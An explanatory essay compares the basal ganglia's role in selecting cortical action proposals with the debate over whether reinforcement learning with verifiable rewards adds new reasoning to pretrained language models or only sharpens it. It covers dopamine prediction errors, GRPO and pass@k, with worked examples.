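# Basal ganglia as selectors of cortical proposals, and reinforcement learning as sharpening of pretrained reasoning

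## How brains and language models produce options and learn from reward

The basal ganglia are a group of linked nuclei (clusters of nerve cells) deep in the forebrain. In one influential account, the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) generates possible actions, and the striatum favours one of them based on what it has learned from past reward. The striatum is the part of the basal ganglia that receives most of their input from the cortex. If this account is right, new behaviour originates in the cortex, and the basal ganglia choose among the actions it generates.

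In 2025 a similar dispute broke out over large language models. Developers now train these models on reward as well as on text. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This raises scores on mathematics and programming tests, often by a lot. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new reasoning or mostly raises the odds of solutions that the model could already produce occasionally.

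No published paper appears to directly compare selection by the striatum with the measurements from language models, so the comparison here is an argument assembled from two separate literatures. Both draw on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), which began in animal psychology, moved into computer science in the 1980s and came back to neuroscience in the 1990s.

### The loop from cortex to striatum and back

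Cells in virtually every part of the cortex, including motor, sensory and emotional areas, send excitatory connections to the striatum, according to the anatomical summary in *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape*. The striatum's projection cells are mostly silent at rest and inhibit their targets when they fire. They act, directly or through intermediate nuclei, on the output nuclei of the basal ganglia, which in primates are the inner segment of the globus pallidus and a part of the substantia nigra. Cells in the output nuclei fire constantly and inhibit the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain that excites the cortex and so completes the loop. When a striatal cell inhibits an output cell, it releases the thalamus from this inhibition, and theories of selection depend on that release.

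Signals enter the loop from a wide span of cortex but return mainly to the frontal areas, where the brain prepares actions and plans. Shipp (2016), in *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections*, bases an interpretation on this asymmetry. Each spot in the striatum gets part of its input from the frontal region to which it eventually sends signals back. Shipp calls this input a "bid" for an action, a signal that the action has entered planning, without the details of how to execute it. The rest of the input is context, such as what the animal sees, its internal state and which other plans are under way. On Shipp's reading, the circuit weighs how much reward the action is likely to earn in that context, compared with its rivals. A more general word for such a bid is a proposal, meaning a candidate action, plan or thought that is available before it is chosen.

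Each bid reaches two classes of striatal cell. Cells in the "direct" pathway promote the action, and cells in the "indirect" pathway restrain it. The context determines which effect is stronger. Neuroscientists use the term gating for letting a represented action or thought take effect or holding it back. The term covers thoughts because parallel loops run through the prefrontal cortex as well as the motor areas, and Shipp extends "action" to cognitive events and emotional states.

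The drop in cell numbers from the striatum to the output nuclei helps explain why so many people have thought the basal ganglia select among options. *Basal ganglia*, a chapter in the online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, cites a count in rats of about 2.8 million cells in the striatum of each hemisphere and roughly 30,000 in the output nuclei. This makes it look as if most candidates must drop out, but the chapter cautions that this doesn't necessarily follow, since 30,000 cells are still plenty to control some 600 muscles in parallel.

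### What dopamine may teach

The striatum needs preferences to choose between options, and the leading theory is that it gets them through dopamine, a chemical that a small population of midbrain cells releases there in large amounts. In this theory, brief rises and falls in dopamine signal a reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected.

The idea of a prediction error is older than the evidence from dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace it to experiments in which animals learned that a cue, say a light, predicts an outcome that matters to them. Leon Kamin trained rats on one cue until that learning was complete and then presented a second cue together with the first. The rats learned next to nothing about the newcomer, although the same outcome followed it. Closeness in time was evidently not enough.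 The outcome had to come as a surprise. The Rescorla-Wagner model of learning turned this into a rule, which in its simplest form is

$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,\delta$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $V$ the reward expected, $\delta$ the prediction error and $\alpha$ a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and every trial brings a reward of 1. The error is 1 on the first trial, 0.8 on the second and 0.64 on the third, and it shrinks towards nothing as the expectation catches up. If the experimenter then withholds the reward, the error is close to −1.

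This version treats each trial as a single event. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's temporal difference learning, from the 1980s, applies the same subtraction from moment to moment, and counts a change in the outlook as if it were part of the reward:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Now a cue that predicts food produces its own error, because it raises the expected future reward.

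In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine cells in macaque monkeys behave in nearly this way. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the cells they recorded fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. When a reward comes late, the cells fire less at the time it was due and more when it arrives, as *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes. Their firing reflects better-than-expected outcomes more fully than worse-than-expected ones, because cells that already fire slowly have little room to fire less.

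If the theory is right, this learning happens through changes to synapses. According to Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, a burst of dopamine strengthens the active connections onto direct-pathway cells and weakens those onto indirect-pathway cells, and a dip does the reverse. So when a proposal leads to a better result than expected, it is selected more easily the next time it arises in the same context. Theorists describe this as an actor (the striatum, which influences behaviour) learning from a critic (the dopamine system, which signals how far results beat or missed expectations).

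The evidence for the theory is causal as well as correlational. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate dopamine cells in rats at the point where a Kamin-style experiment should have prevented learning, and the rats learned. But some findings don't fit the theory. Many dopamine cells carry signals that do not look like prediction errors, and dopamine in one part of the striatum ramps up as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, which the standard model does not predict. Dudhabhate and Costa also place the clearest prediction-error signals in the pathway to the ventral (lower) striatum, while the actor is usually placed in the dorsolateral part, near the top and outer side. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that a single error signal trains a single chooser.

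### From a base model to a trained one

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A base model is one that developers have trained only to predict text in this way, before any training on reward. To get an answer from it, a program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a problem $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

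$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A base model therefore assigns a probability to every possible answer, including gibberish. The probability of any particular long answer is tiny. For example, if a reasoning trace (the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer) has 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the whole trace has a probability of about 1 in 23,000. The useful quantity is $p$, the total probability of all the answers that end correctly, which is the chance that a single sampled answer is right. It depends on the prompt's wording and the sampling settings as well as on the model.

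A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability, which strictly includes almost anything one could type. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even randomly drawn tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Claims about what a model "can already do" therefore make sense only for a stated number of samples, and in practice support means the outputs that appear within that number.

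Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) aims to raise $p$. The model samples answers to a problem, and a program called the verifier marks each answer 1 if the final result matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine all its probabilities. Much of the method's appeal is that no person has to grade the answers. The mark usually depends only on the outcome, so a muddled trace that reaches the right number by luck still gets a 1. Yue and colleagues write the goal as maximising the expected reward over the training problems, which equals the average of $p$ because the reward is 1 or 0.

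Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for the job, and it comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the current model writes a group of complete answers, or rollouts: 64 of them in that paper, 8 in the controlled comparisons by Yue and colleagues. GRPO then gives each rollout $i$ an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the rollout inherits this number. Where it is positive the update raises the probability of those tokens in that place, and where it is negative the update lowers it. Say that 2 rollouts out of 8 are right. The mean is 0.25, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 is right, the lone success gets +2.65, so a rare success earns a harder push than a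 common one.

The algorithm keeps its steps small in two ways. It gives no extra credit for moving a token's probability beyond a narrow band around its old value, and it applies a penalty that pulls the model back towards a reference copy of itself, though some training runs leave the penalty out. *DeepSeekMath* trained a second network to grade the answers instead of using a plain check for its rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula but replaces the grader's score with the 0-or-1 mark.

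The group's mean reward plays the same role as expected reward in a prediction error. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, estimates the expected reward by training an extra network about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves the memory that network would need.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a side effect of comparing each reward with the group mean. If every rollout for a problem fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to learning from reward. The same happens when every rollout succeeds, but then there is less left to learn. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p = 0.02$, all 8 rollouts in a group fail about 85 per cent of the time.

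### Counting success over many attempts

The dispute about language models turns largely on one measure, pass@k: the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a single problem the formula takes one line. An attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

For a set of problems, one applies the formula to each problem and then averages the results. Averaging $p$ first and then applying the formula gives a higher number.

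*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the measure standard with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the paper's 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2 per cent with a hundred attempts at each. Three of the problems shown in the paper had single-attempt success rates of 90, 17 and 0.5 per cent. Over a hundred attempts, the formula makes success practically certain on the first two and 39 per cent likely on the last.

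Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a finite sample. They draw $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute for each problem

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers, picked from the $n$ without replacement, are all wrong. With 10 answers, 1 of them correct, and $k = 5$, the estimate is 50 per cent. Putting the observed success rate of 0.1 into the first formula instead gives 41 per cent. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased, and its estimates are too low on average.

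*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the estimator: the samples must be independent draws for the same prompt, and $n$ must be reasonably large relative to $k$. Yue and colleagues set $n$ equal to the largest $k$ they plot. At that point the formula returns 1 for a problem with any correct answer among its samples and 0 for a problem with none, so it does not reduce sampling noise at all. A problem with a true $p$ of 0.005 has about a 37 per cent chance of going unsolved in 200 samples.

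Pass@k also assumes a perfect judge that can recognise a correct answer among the $k$ attempts. A version of Codex with further training on correct functions produced at least one working program for 77.5 per cent of problems in a hundred attempts. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt with the highest average token probability, without running the tests, the chosen program worked for 44.5 per cent of problems. Producing a good option and recognising it are separate abilities, in software as in animals. Researchers use pass@k with a large, stated $k$ to estimate a model's coverage, the set of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

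### Two problems, two models

One model can be better than another at some problems and worse at others. In an invented test with two problems, A and B, a base model solves A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.02. After training on reward, it solves A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 45.0% |
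| 2 | 27.5% | 49.5% |
| 6 | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 32 | 73.8% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores 45 per cent and the base model 16. The trained model solves A almost at once but cannot solve B, so its score soon stops rising. The base model's score keeps rising because it has a 2 per cent chance of solving B on each attempt, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts nearly certain. The base model overtakes the trained one at $k = 7$.

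Yue and colleagues open their paper with a drawing of this situation, in which training also makes a Problem A easier but leaves the model unable to solve a Problem B. This can happen because all problems share one set of weights, so an update that helps with A also changes the probabilities on B. It is harder to determine why the curves cross for real models than for a toy example with two problems.

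The trained model is better for someone who asks a question once and takes the reply, but someone with a reliable checker and a lot of computing time would do better with the base model, at least on this test.

The zero in the example is also an idealisation. Suppose the trained model's chance on B is 1 in 10,000. Its score at 256 attempts is then 51.3 per cent, almost the same as with a chance of zero, but at around 50,000 attempts it would match the base model's score at 256. We therefore cannot tell from 256 samples whether training has removed the solution to B or only made it very rare.

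### Choosing among options or making new ones

Reward may choose among existing options or help produce new ones. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience treats it as a central question whether the basal ganglia pick a single winner or make graded adjustments to many streams of activity, with the final selection happening further downstream. It leans towards the second view. The same chapter says that signals from the basal ganglia may also train the cortex, in which case reward would help produce the options too.

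Researchers give three main accounts of what reinforcement learning does to a pretrained language model. The first is that it sharpens the model, moving probability towards some of the outputs the base model can already produce without adding new ones. Yue and colleagues are the best-known advocates of this view. The second is that the right training lets a model solve problems that the base model does not solve in any realistic number of attempts. Cai and colleagues propose a test to distinguish these two accounts. If the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts, the second account is correct for those problems. The third is that the base model already has the separate skills, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that leads nowhere, and learns from reward when to use them in a solution.

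## The case that the basal ganglia choose among actions the cortex proposes

The selection hypothesis grew partly out of the study of movement disorders. People with degenerative diseases of the basal ganglia may hold rigid, abnormal postures, move slowly, or make movements they don't intend. According to the encyclopaedia article *Models of basal ganglia*, one of the first modern models, from around 1990, attributed the slowness in Parkinson's disease to output cells that fire too much and so inhibit the thalamus and cortex.

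Mink (1996), in *The basal ganglia*, proposed a more general account. He argued that voluntary movements are generated not by the basal ganglia but by the cortex and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. In his view, the basal ganglia inhibit a broad range of interfering motor programs and lift the inhibition from the desired one. He attributed slow movements, abnormal postures and involuntary muscle activity all to a failure to inhibit competing programs.

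### Why a brain might need a central selector

In *The basal ganglia* (1999), Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney ask why a brain would need a separate structure to choose among actions. They point out that an animal has many systems that can control its behaviour, such as those for feeding, drinking and escape, but only one set of muscles. When two systems call for incompatible movements, something has to determine which one takes effect.

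One solution is to let every system inhibit every other, so that the most active one silences the rest. This works, but $n$ competing systems need $n(n-1)$ connections, whereas a central selector needs only $2n$, one to and one from each system. For 10 systems that is 90 connections against 20, and for 100 it is 9,900 against 200. Adding an eleventh system takes 20 new connections in the first design and 2 in the second. The central selector needs fewer connections only when there are more than three systems, so the argument matters for a brain with many systems spread over long distances.

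Another solution is a fixed ranking, as in the roboticist Rodney Brooks's robots, where higher layers of control override lower ones. But the designer has to decide the ranking in advance, which gets harder as the robot gets more complicated. Animals also seem more flexible than that. A hungry animal will usually eat before it drinks, but thirst can reverse the order, and a faint sign of danger can interrupt both.

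Redgrave and colleagues also list what a good selector should do. It should settle a close contest quickly and completely, and prevent the losing actions from distorting the winning one. It also needs some persistence. Without it, an animal about equally hungry and thirsty would keep switching between single bites and sips, and never finish eating or drinking.

The wiring argument shows that a central selector would save wiring, but not that the brain has one. Redgrave and colleagues accept that much selection happens elsewhere in the brain without a central device. Their more direct evidence comes from experiments that interfere with basal ganglia output. When researchers inject muscimol, a drug that silences the output cells, into a rat's substantia nigra, the rat seems unable to stop itself from turning towards anything that touches its whiskers and biting it if it can. Unlike a normal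 rat, it also doesn't get used to the touch.

The rat can still follow a moving object with its head and bite it accurately, even though its basal ganglia no longer send any of their normal signals about the movement. Other circuits must therefore work out how to turn and bite, while the basal ganglia normally help determine whether the rat does so. This is good evidence for gating, but less direct evidence that the basal ganglia compare several candidates and pick the best, because the experiment removes the inhibition altogether.

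### How one action gets through

The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. At rest, the constant firing of the output cells inhibits movement centres in the brainstem as well as the thalamus. In monkeys these cells fire about 60 to 80 times a second, according to Ceballos (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Semantic Selection*, a doctoral dissertation.
2. Several proposals become active at once. The nerve fibres that carry a command towards the motor system often have side branches to the striatum, so the striatum receives a copy of each command.
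3. Striatal cells that respond to the strongest proposal silence the output cells in the same channel, which frees their targets. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition.
4. The subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that also receives input from the cortex, excites output cells across all the channels. This maintains or increases the inhibition of rival actions.
5. The freed part of the thalamus excites the cortex, which strengthens the winning proposal and helps it to last.

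Disinhibition allows an action but doesn't generate the command for it. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience compares it to a green traffic light, which lets cars through but doesn't move them.

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (1998), in *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device*, tested whether a circuit wired like this could select among actions. They gave each action a number, its salience, for how strongly the animal's needs and surroundings favour it. In one simulation, an action with a salience of 0.6 started first and the circuit selected it. A second action with a salience of 0.5 started next, and the circuit kept it suppressed. When a third with a salience of 0.8 started, the circuit selected it and suppressed the other two.

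They then removed one internal connection, from the outer segment of the globus pallidus to the subthalamic nucleus. Without it, the circuit did not fully release the winner. Inhibition of the first action rose as soon as the weaker second one became active. The connection seems to adjust the broad inhibition to the number of competitors. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001), by the same three researchers, divides the circuit into a "selection" pathway and a "control" pathway that regulates it, instead of the usual direct and indirect pathways.

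*Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024) describes a small robot controlled by an extended version of the model. The robot switches between five behaviours, such as following a wall and picking up a cylinder that stands for food, according to simulated hunger and fear. With a moderate level of simulated dopamine, it carried out one behaviour at a time. As the level fell, its movements slowed and eventually it could not start them, although stronger sensory or motivational signals partly restored them. Too much dopamine let fragments of losing actions into its movements and could make it switch behaviours more often. The resemblance between the low-dopamine results and Parkinson's disease is encouraging, but the robot is evidence only that such a circuit can select actions, and other circuits might do it as well.

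### What one reward changes

The steady background level of dopamine affects how easily any action is selected, as in the robot, while brief rises and falls in dopamine drive the learning.

The usual rule has three factors. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, write it as

$$\Delta w = f(\delta)\cdot y \cdot x$$

where $w$ is the strength of a connection from a cortical cell to a striatal cell, $x$ is the activity of the cortical cell, $y$ is the activity of the striatal cell, and $\delta$ is the amount of dopamine above or below its normal level. The function $f$ rises with dopamine for cells in the direct pathway and falls with it for cells in the indirect pathway. All three factors have to be present. If either cell is silent, or if dopamine stays at its normal level in the simplest version, the connection doesn't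 change.

In an invented example, a rat can press a left lever, press a right lever, or groom. The cortex proposes all three equally strongly, with $x = 1$, and the example omits the indirect pathway for now. The connections onto the direct-pathway cells have strengths of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30, respectively, so the left lever would normally win. On this trial, random variation raises the signal for the right lever by 0.08 to 0.53, so the rat presses it and gets food.

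Suppose the reward is 1 and the rat expected 0.5, so $\delta = 0.5$. With $f(\delta) = 0.2\,\delta$, and with the losing striatal cells silent after the competition, the result is:

| Proposal | Weight before | Striatal activity after the choice | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lever | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Right lever | 0.45 | 1 | +0.10 | 0.55 |
| Groom | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

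The next time the same situation comes up, the basal ganglia choose the right lever without relying on chance. The cortex proposed the same three actions both times, and only the preference among them has changed.

The competition also matters for learning, because the system needs some way to mark the action the animal took. If the losing cells had kept firing in proportion to their original signals, the left lever's weight would have risen by 0.05 and the right lever's by about 0.053. The left lever would still be ahead, at 0.55 against about 0.50, but the rat would have learned almost nothing about which lever produced the food.

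### The trouble with the indirect pathway

Marking the chosen action is harder once the indirect pathway is included. Mink's and Redgrave's accounts, as Lindsey and colleagues summarise them, imply that when an animal acts, direct-pathway cells in the striatum promote the chosen action while indirect-pathway cells suppress the others. If the action turns out badly, dopamine dips, which strengthens the active connections onto the indirect-pathway cells. Because those cells are suppressing the actions the animal did not take, the animal becomes less likely to try the alternatives and more likely to repeat its mistake.

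In simulations by Lindsey and colleagues, a circuit with this arrangement learned a task with two cues and two actions when correct choices were rewarded, but not when wrong choices were punished. The problem would disappear if the indirect pathway learned very slowly, but other experiments suggest that this pathway plays a significant part in learning.

Their solution separates the signal for choosing from the signal for learning. After an action has been selected, the striatum receives an efference copy, a signal that reports which action the animal is taking. This excites both the cells that promote that action and the cells that suppress it. A choice depends on the difference in activity between the two kinds of cell, so exciting both equally doesn't disturb it. Learning depends on their sum:

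$$\Delta(y_D - y_I) \propto \delta\,(y_D + y_I)$$

Here $y_D$ and $y_I$ are the activities of the direct and indirect cells for one action. Dopamine has the opposite effect on indirect cells, but the minus sign on the left cancels this and leaves a plus on the right. A dip in dopamine now lowers the preference for the action that preceded it, as it should.

The lever example shows the difference. Each proposal keeps its direct weight from after the reward and now also has an indirect weight of 0.20. The preference for an action is its direct weight minus its indirect weight, so it is 0.30 for the left lever and 0.35 for the right. The rat presses the right lever, expects a reward of 0.5 again and gets nothing, so $\delta = -0.5$ and every affected weight changes by 0.10.

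| Arrangement | Left lever | Right lever | Preferred next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.30 | 0.35 | Right |
| Standard activity, both pathways learn from the dip | 0.20 | 0.25 | Right |
| Standard activity, only the indirect pathway learns from it | 0.20 | 0.35 | Right |
| Efference copy excites both kinds of cell for the right lever | 0.30 | 0.15 | Left |

With the standard pattern of activity, the failure leaves the right lever's lead unchanged at best and can triple it, but the rat switches levers with the efference copy.

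Lindsey and colleagues checked their prediction against existing recordings from freely moving mice. As their model predicts, direct-pathway activity was more closely related to indirect-pathway activity shortly afterwards than shortly before. Around the start of a particular movement, the difference in activity between the two kinds of cell rose before the sum of their activity did. The result also held in four mice in which researchers had recorded both kinds of cell at once. These mice received no explicit rewards, however, so the recordings support the predicted order of activity but don't directly show that it produces correct learning.

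If the solution is right, the selection hypothesis survives in a modified form. The striatum still helps to choose, but much of its activity during a movement reflects a choice that has already been made. The striatum could also learn from actions that the motor cortex and the cerebellum drive without the basal ganglia, because an efference copy would let it learn from the results. Computer scientists call this off-policy learning, in which a system learns about one way of behaving from actions produced by another. Lindsey and colleagues calculate that it would need a dopamine signal that reflects both the reward and how unexpected the action was, and they report signs of such a signal in the dorsolateral striatum.

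### From movements to thoughts

Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the circuit does the same job for thinking, by selecting which cortical systems get access to limited memory or attention. We would then expect signals in the striatum to be diverse. If emotion or perception affects how salient an option is, striatal cells will reflect emotion and perception, even if the striatum only selects.

Seth Herd and colleagues, in *Neural mechanisms of human decision-making* (2021), applied this idea to plans and decisions in a neural network model. In the model, areas of the cortex propose one candidate plan. Other areas may then predict its outcome, which takes time but improves accuracy. The basal ganglia accept or reject the plan according to how often similar plans have earned rewards in similar contexts. If they reject it, the cortex proposes another. Because the plans come one at a time,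 a person could consider many without holding them all in mind at once, and the basal ganglia would only need to make a yes-or-no decision about each.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a related scheme in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The scheme is a synthesis of neuroscience and machine learning, not an experimentally tested model. A "Thought Generator", roughly the cortex, produces a thought, which may include a plan. "Thought Assessors", which Byrnes places largely in the striatum and related structures, predict the thought's consequences, including how rewarding it would be. The hypothalamus and brainstem, rather than the striatum, then decide whether to keep or drop the thought, using these predictions and their own information about the body.

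Words with several meanings offer a way to test whether this selection extends to thought. When people read "bank" on its own, its money and river meanings both become active quickly, and then the more common one is usually selected. The meanings resemble competing proposals, and brain imaging suggests that the basal ganglia are involved. Ceballos cites one study in which the basal ganglia were more active when people read ambiguous sentences than unambiguous ones. In another study, healthy people showed no trace of the rarer meaning after a long delay, while people with Parkinson's disease kept several meanings active.

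Ceballos, Stocco and Prat (2019), in *The Role of Basal Ganglia Reinforcement Learning in Lexical Priming*, looked for a link between lexical priming and learning from reward. They gave 140 monolingual students two tasks. In one, the students saw an ambiguous word, such as "bank", then a second word after 150 or 850 milliseconds, and judged whether the two were related. The second word matched either the common meaning of the first ("money") or the rare one ("river"). In the other task, they learned by trial and error which of several unfamiliar symbols were most often correct, with success rates from 20 to 80 per cent. The researchers then sorted the students by whether they learned mainly from success (44 "Choosers"), mainly from failure (38 "Avoiders") or about equally from both (52 "Balanced").

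The students were right about 90 per cent of the time for common meanings and 55 per cent for rare ones. After the long delay, Choosers were about 8.3 percentage points more accurate on rare meanings than Balanced students, and Avoiders about 8.6 points more accurate. The groups had similar reading experience. A computer model of learning by reward, with different learning rates for success and failure, predicted 63 per cent accuracy for Choosers, 62 for Avoiders and 55 for Balanced students.

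Ceballos and colleagues note that simple gating does not explain these results well. If the direct pathway selects the common meaning and the indirect pathway suppresses the rare one, Choosers and Avoiders should settle the competition differently, but they performed almost identically. Ceballos and colleagues' explanation is that balanced learners accurately estimate how rare a meaning is, while the other two groups overrate the rare meaning relative to the common one. They also allow that an area of the frontal cortex may do most of the selecting, with the basal ganglia supplying a bias. The study measured only behaviour, and its conclusions about the basal ganglia rest on the symbol task, which earlier work on genes and on patients with Parkinson's disease had linked to the two pathways. The results are therefore stronger evidence that reward learning affects the choice between meanings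 than that the striatum acts as a gate.

### Where the options come from

The selection hypothesis explains how the brain chooses among actions in much more detail than where those actions come from. In their simulations, Gurney and colleagues supplied the competing actions and their salience. The robot's designers hand-coded its five behaviours and hand-tuned the weights that determine each one's salience. These models show how a circuit can choose among good options, but they don't explain how a brain gets them.

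Some options don't come from the cortex. Redgrave and colleagues note that rats still feed, groom, mate and defend themselves after their cortex is removed, while damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours. *Mechanisms for selection of basic motor programs* (2005) describes networks in the brainstem and spinal cord for walking, chewing, swallowing and other basic movements, which the output cells of the basal ganglia inhibit until they are needed. Evolution has supplied much of this repertoire, but that doesn't explain where new plans or unfamiliar arguments come from, and the cortex matters most for these.

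The hypothesis also doesn't settle whether reward changes the options themselves. On the strictest reading, reward changes only the connections from cortex to striatum, so the options stay the same. Under the three-factor rule, if the cortex never proposes an action, $x$ is zero and so is the change in weight, however large the reward would have been. (GRPO has a similar problem when every rollout in a group fails.) Reward can turn a rare choice into a habit, but only after the action has occurred at least once.

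Redgrave and colleagues leave room for a less strict view, asking how the units that the basal ganglia select change as a skill becomes automatic. A beginner on the piano chooses one note after another, while an expert can start a whole phrase with a single decision. If repeated, rewarded selection joins separate movements into a sequence that the brain can select as a whole, it creates a new option from existing parts. In the model by Herd and colleagues, dopamine trains the cortex as well as the basal ganglia, so reward affects which plans the cortex proposes. Some experiments also suggest that the basal ganglia teach the cortex, or set how vigorously an animal moves, instead of choosing what it does.

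## The case that the basal ganglia shape and teach actions rather than choose them

Surgeons can relieve the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease by destroying or disrupting the output of the basal ganglia, with only marginal effects on patients' thinking. *A Computational Model of Dual Competition between the Basal Ganglia and the Cortex* (Topalidou, Kase and colleagues, 2019) describes this as an old conundrum. If the basal ganglia choose what a person does, such damage ought to make choosing hard. Part of the explanation may be that in Parkinson's disease the indirect pathway outweighs the direct one and blocks movement, while a lesion removes the influence of both. But if patients can still choose and start actions without normal signals from the basal ganglia, other circuits must do much of the choosing.

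### Adjusting many muscles at once

The selection hypothesis fits actions that exclude each other, such as eating and fleeing. But almost any movement uses many muscles together, each to a different degree. O'Reilly and colleagues argue in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience that the motor part of the basal ganglia adjusts many muscle groups in parallel. For each group, the balance of activity in the direct and indirect pathways sets how freely it can act. Motor centres in the midbrain and spinal cord then combine these influences into one movement, so the striatum does not have to select a single action.

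Recordings support part of this. The cells that promote an action and the cells that restrain it are both active while the animal performs it, which also fits the efference-copy account. Few studies have recorded from the output nuclei, but those that did found cells whose activity varied smoothly with the position of particular muscles. The striatum also seems poorly suited to a contest between actions, because its cells inhibit each other only sparsely and weakly. But the contest could take place elsewhere. In rats, the outer segment of the globus pallidus has only about 46,000 cells per hemisphere, far fewer than the striatum, so rival signals can meet there more easily. O'Reilly and colleagues put the competition there in their model.

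A maze experiment that O'Reilly and colleagues discuss suggests that part of the striatum does help to choose, but earlier than one might expect. A rat hears a click, runs down a corridor, and then hears a sound that signals whether to turn left or right for food. In the lower, inner part of the striatum, some cells fired at the click and others around the time of the reward. The researchers found no cells that responded to the turn signal, even early in training. O'Reilly and colleagues infer that this region commits the animal to a goal at the start of the run.

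The striatum might also score the options and leave the choice to later stages. Drammis, Lynch and Friedman, in *The functional role of the striatum as an action evaluation circuit*, simulate a striatum that turns each cortical bid into a positive and a negative value. The score of each option depends on its rivals. If one leaves out the connections between the striatal cells, the equations settle at

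$$x_i = \frac{B\,I_i}{A + I_i + \sum_k I_k}$$

where $I_i$ is an input from the cortex, the sum runs over all the inputs, and the constants are $A = 0.05$ and $B = 3$. Two options with inputs of 0.5 and 0.3 get scores of 1.11 and 0.78, a gap of 0.33. If a third option with an input of 0.3 appears, the scores fall to 0.91 and 0.62, and the gap shrinks to 0.29. With the same random noise on every score, the animal will now pick the worse of the original two more often. Humans and monkeys do choose less reliably between two options as a distracting third becomes more valuable, and the full simulation reproduced this. The match shows that a striatum that only scores options could account for the behaviour, but so could other circuits that scale their inputs in the same way.

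### Deciding when instead of what

An animal can earn more reward by choosing better, but also by choosing faster, because it then gets more chances. Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The urge to decide and act*, propose that the basal ganglia control the speed of choice through a signal they call urgency. It rises while the animal deliberates and pushes it to commit to whichever option is ahead.

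A simplified version of their reasoning starts from the rate of reward for a decision made after time $t$:

$$R(t) = \frac{p(t)\,U - C}{t + H}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of choosing correctly, $U$ is the value of the reward, $C$ is the effort of moving, and $H$ is the time the animal spends on moving, collecting the reward and waiting for the next trial. Carland and colleagues use an example with $H$ at 3 seconds and $C$ at 30 per cent of the reward. Suppose the animal would be right 80 per cent of the time after half a second and 85 per cent after one second. Its reward rate would be 0.143 per second if it acted early and 0.138 if it waited, so it should act early. If waiting raised its accuracy to 90 per cent, the rate would be 0.150 and it should wait. Since extra evidence usually helps less and less, a good policy is for the animal to require less certainty as time passes. Adding a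 rising urgency signal to the evidence has this effect.

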